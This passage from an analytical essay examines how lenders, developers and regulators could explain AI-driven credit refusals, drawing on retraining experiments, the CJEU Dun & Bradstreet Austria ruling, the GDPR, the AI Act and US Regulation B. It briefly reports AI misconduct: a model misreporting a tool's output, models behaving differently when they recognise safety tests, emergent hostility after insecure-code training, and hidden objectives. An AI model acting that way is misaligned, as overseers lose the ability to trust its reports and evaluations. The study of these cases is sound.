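A better method can reduce the first part but not the second. Fixing the initial weights and the order of the data avoids the second part, because only the chosen examples then change. This suits a question about the one model that refused our applicant, but a developer deciding whether to use the forum posts in future models needs the average over many runs.

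Repeated runs are practical for fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights on secure and insecure code, using five random seeds for each, and reported the range of results. Repeating pretraining quickly becomes impractical. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model learned from about 5,900 times as many tokens as the largest model in the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues. Ten runs with the forum posts and ten without would mean training a model of that size 20 times to answer one question.

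A developer could train small models instead. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites research by Khaddaj and colleagues in which training data affected small and large models in correlated ways. But this won't work for every behaviour. The hostility that followed training on insecure code was nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in GPT-4.1, so a developer who trained only a small model could have missed it.

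### Which answers a requirement could demand

A regulator could reasonably require any lender to report what its model decides under a different instruction, provided the regulator specifies the instruction and the number of runs. It could also require a lender that fine-tunes a model to keep the original and rerun disputed applications on it. Both tests take little enough computation to run for an individual applicant, and neither relies on the model's own explanation.

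Asking for retraining would be reasonable when someone has a specific suspicion about the fine-tuning data. The lender or developer could train several versions without the suspected examples, or with the same examples in another context, and report every result. Influence scores can help them choose which examples to test. The scores should not count as proof that an example caused a refusal, except in the narrow settings where researchers have checked them against retraining.

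Edits to a model's internal representation of a goal suit a developer's investigation better than a letter. The developer should compare each edit with random changes of the same size and describe the result as the effect of changing an internal state, without claiming to have found the model's real motive.

Developers should not be required to give a definite answer about what a large model would have decided after different pretraining. They could supply experiments on smaller models, stating the models' size and the variation between runs, but nobody could check whether the answer held for the model that refused our applicant.

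## What existing law requires of an explanation

Courts and legislators have mostly dealt with simpler questions than what a model would have decided if it had been trained differently. The leading European case began with a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned a customer identified as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused her a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk.

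The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position several rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or her consent permits such a decision, she can still have a human step in, give her own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires that information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

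The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this didn't explain how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency sent nothing more, so CK asked the Administrative Court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. His minimum was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
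- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, as with an age band

The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. For our lender, this would mean handing over the table of points, the applicant's own values and a year of other people's scores.

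The Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month. The explanation appeared unfaithful, which was easy to see because it contradicted the refusal.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts. That court ruled in February 2025 that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Because of the word "actually", faithfulness is part of the legal duty. If the agency had described some other method to CK, it would still have had to explain the one that led to the phone company's refusal.

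The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". A company can't meet its duty by sending only such a formula, though the judgment doesn't forbid sending one along with a plain explanation. Because the Court specified a "complex" formula, the formula alone may be enough for a rule as short as our lender's, which anyone can apply by adding up. CK must be able to tell which of her data the agency used, and the agency must explain its system even if the system is complex.

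The Court set no limit on length. It said the right covers "all relevant information" about the procedure but also required the explanation to be concise, so national courts will have to decide how much a company can leave out. The Vienna court had asked whether CK could demand information on the origin of the parameters, which might have included how the agency chose its weights. The Court didn't mention origin in its answer, so our lender could probably leave out why savings are worth 1 point.

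The Court said the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. This kind of hypothetical answer resembles the nearest-input method that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It is only an example of an acceptable explanation, since "inter alia" means "among other things" and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention hypothetical answers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is equally cautious, saying that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

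A lender that chose this method could tell our applicant that she would have got the loan with savings. But she wouldn't learn from that alone that the lender also used her job and her default record, and the phrase "the extent" suggests that one change, chosen for the lender's convenience, isn't enough. The lender would be safer listing the four facts first and then giving both changes that would have reversed the decision.

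The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The applicant might then get a short explanation, while the authority or court gets the formula and can check the explanation against it.

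This works when the company has a formula that an official can check. A lender using a language model could hand over 1.6 trillion weights without helping the official check whether the refusal letter was true. The Court did not have to decide what happens when a company doesn't know which principles its system applies. On a strict reading, the lender is not allowed to let such a system refuse people by itself. A more lenient court might accept tested answers about how changes to an application would affect the decision, which a lender can obtain without understanding the model's internals.

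### The AI Act and the loan officer

The GDPR right to this information covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right may still not cover a decision by a loan officer who reads a model's recommendation and then weighs the case herself.

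Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more of these cases, because it applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must affect the person significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing-industry body Leaseurope, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

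Under Article 86, she can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The duty falls on the organisation using the system, which may know little about how it works. Because the explanation need cover only the "main elements" of the decision, it can leave things out, but the article doesn't specify how much. Explaining the system's "role" might require only a statement that the model recommended refusal and the officer agreed, in which case a lender could comply without describing anything inside the model. The article sets no length and doesn't mention hypothetical questions. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source of rights for someone refused by software without human involvement.

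Read literally, the amended EU AI Act has let people use Article 86 since 2 August 2026, though the date is less clear than it should be. The Act generally applies from that day, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The amended Act's *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general date for everything not listed as an exception.

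However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 covers no systems before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, and that the Omnibus could have postponed Article 86 by name but didn't. The applicant's reading fits the text better, but until a court settles the question, it would be safer for her to rely on the GDPR where she can.

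### What model developers must write down

Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act also require companies that supply general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. They must also describe the training data, including where it came from and how they selected it. Some openly licensed models are exempt. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025 as the starting date for these duties, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then.

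These documents contain more about how a decision process arose than any refusal letter does, but an applicant has no right to see them. The developer must give them on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. Companies that build the model into their own products receive separate information about its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

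A lender that builds its own system on such a model could therefore learn something about the model's limits, but probably not enough to explain a particular refusal. The AI Office could learn more about the training but would still have to work out which parts mattered. Developers have to describe the data, but a description is less useful to an investigator than the exact text in its original order. A model can also learn something different from what its developer designed it to optimise for. For example, documentation of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code training could have listed every task without giving any sign of the hostility that followed.

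### Specific reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, also publishes official comments on it.

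Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The comment sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It gives no evidence for this advice comparable to the experiments on explanation size. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. Disclosing these factors doesn't replace giving the reasons for the refusal.

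The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal factor, even one the applicant would find odd, such as the age of her car. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. By that standard, our lender could give only "income" and "savings" as its reasons.

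The comment accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, the result for ours is:

| Fact | Average points | Her points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No past default | 1.5 | 3 | None |
| Long-held job | 1 | 2 | None |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

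The other method compares her with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. If that means 6 or 7 points, her shortfall is 3 for income and still 0.5 for savings. Both methods rank income first, and a lender could argue that such a small shortfall in savings isn't a principal reason. Yet more savings alone would have got her the loan. The methods measure how far she fell behind other people, so a notice could follow them and still omit a change that would have reversed the decision.

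The comment is clearer about automatic refusals. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers a refusal by itself, the lender must disclose that fact. A lender whose software refuses anyone with a fraud flag would therefore have to name the flag, even if the applicant also scored too low to qualify.

Both methods for choosing reasons need a separate score for each factor, which a language model doesn't produce. For lending decisions that don't use a scoring system, the comment refers to factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, which doesn't fit a language model either. The lender would have to find another way to identify the factors accurately.

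CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a later circular on using sample forms for refusal notices.

The withdrawal had little effect on the law itself. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)) points out that the bureau withdrew 67 documents together without criticising the reasoning in any of them. The statute, the regulation and the official comments stayed the same, and a court may still find the circular persuasive. The centre writes for lawyers who represent consumers, but its conclusion seems right, because the duty to give accurate reasons never depended on the circular. Enforcement may change more. The bureau said that it might reissue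 some guidance but would not prioritise enforcing it in the meantime, so more may depend on applicants who sue.

In April 2026 the bureau changed other parts of Regulation B. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B*, it deleted the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The bureau now holds that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. National Law Review's *Interagency Special Purpose Credit Program Statement Rescinded* reports that the changes took effect on 21 July and face a court challenge. If they survive, a lender would still have to disclose that an applicant's address was a principal reason for refusing her, but she would find it harder to use that information in a claim under the Act if the lender had not meant to discriminate.

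### Six kinds of explanation in Britain

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published guidance that is broader than any of these rules. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types:

- rationale, meaning the reasons for the decision
- responsibility, meaning who developed and manages the system and whom to ask for a human review
- data, meaning what information went into the decision and how the organisation used it
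- fairness, meaning what the organisation did to avoid bias and whether it treated the person equitably
- safety and performance, meaning what it did to make the system accurate and reliable
- impact, meaning how it considered the effects on the person and on society

An organisation doesn't have to give everyone all six. It should choose which to give based on the decision and the reader, and it may need to give an auditor a different amount of detail than it gives an applicant.

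The guidance doesn't set a length for explanations. A rationale explanation can include how the organisation verified the system against formal specifications and a translation of the system's workings into everyday language, which is close to the division of labour in the Bosch tool. A data explanation can cover where the training data came from and how the organisation checked and labelled it. The ICO also says that people may use the reasons to work out what to change before applying again, though it doesn't list answers to hypothetical questions as a separate type of explanation.

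For each type, the ICO separates explanations of the outcome from explanations of the process, which show that the organisation followed good practice. With guidance this broad, a lender could send our applicant several pages about its bias reviews and the managers responsible, which would justify the system without explaining why she was 1 point short. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal first needs the outcome part of the rationale.

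### Conduct that isn't a decision about anyone

The rules differ most in what they let an organisation leave out, and none of them clearly obliges it to answer hypothetical questions.

| Rule | Form | Size | What it may leave out | Hypothetical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | Plain language | Concise, no number | The full formula and most steps | One acceptable method |
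| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful" | No limit | Everything but the system's role and the main elements | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, model documentation | Technical documents | No limit | Reasons for individual outputs | Not mentioned |
| US credit rules | Specific reasons | Four reasons advised | How or why a factor counted | Not required |
| UK guidance | Everyday language, with technical support | Depends on the reader | Types the reader doesn't need | Not a separate type |

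Apart from the documentation duty, these rules are mainly for people affected by particular decisions. General-purpose models do many things that involve no decision about a particular person. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although its code tool had returned 492, and a model may behave differently because it recognises a safety test. A user or a member of the public who wanted to know why would have no obvious claim under Article 15, Article 86 or American credit law.

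A regulator has more options. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's powers to request information and to inspect remotely or on site. The Omnibus also gave the office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office could use these powers to investigate a model's behaviour, but the documentation that a developer must already have describes how it built the model, not why the model did a particular thing.

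Reports of serious incidents may come closer, because they start from an actual event. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 for incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. A developer that discovered a hidden objective before it caused any harm might have no incident to report.
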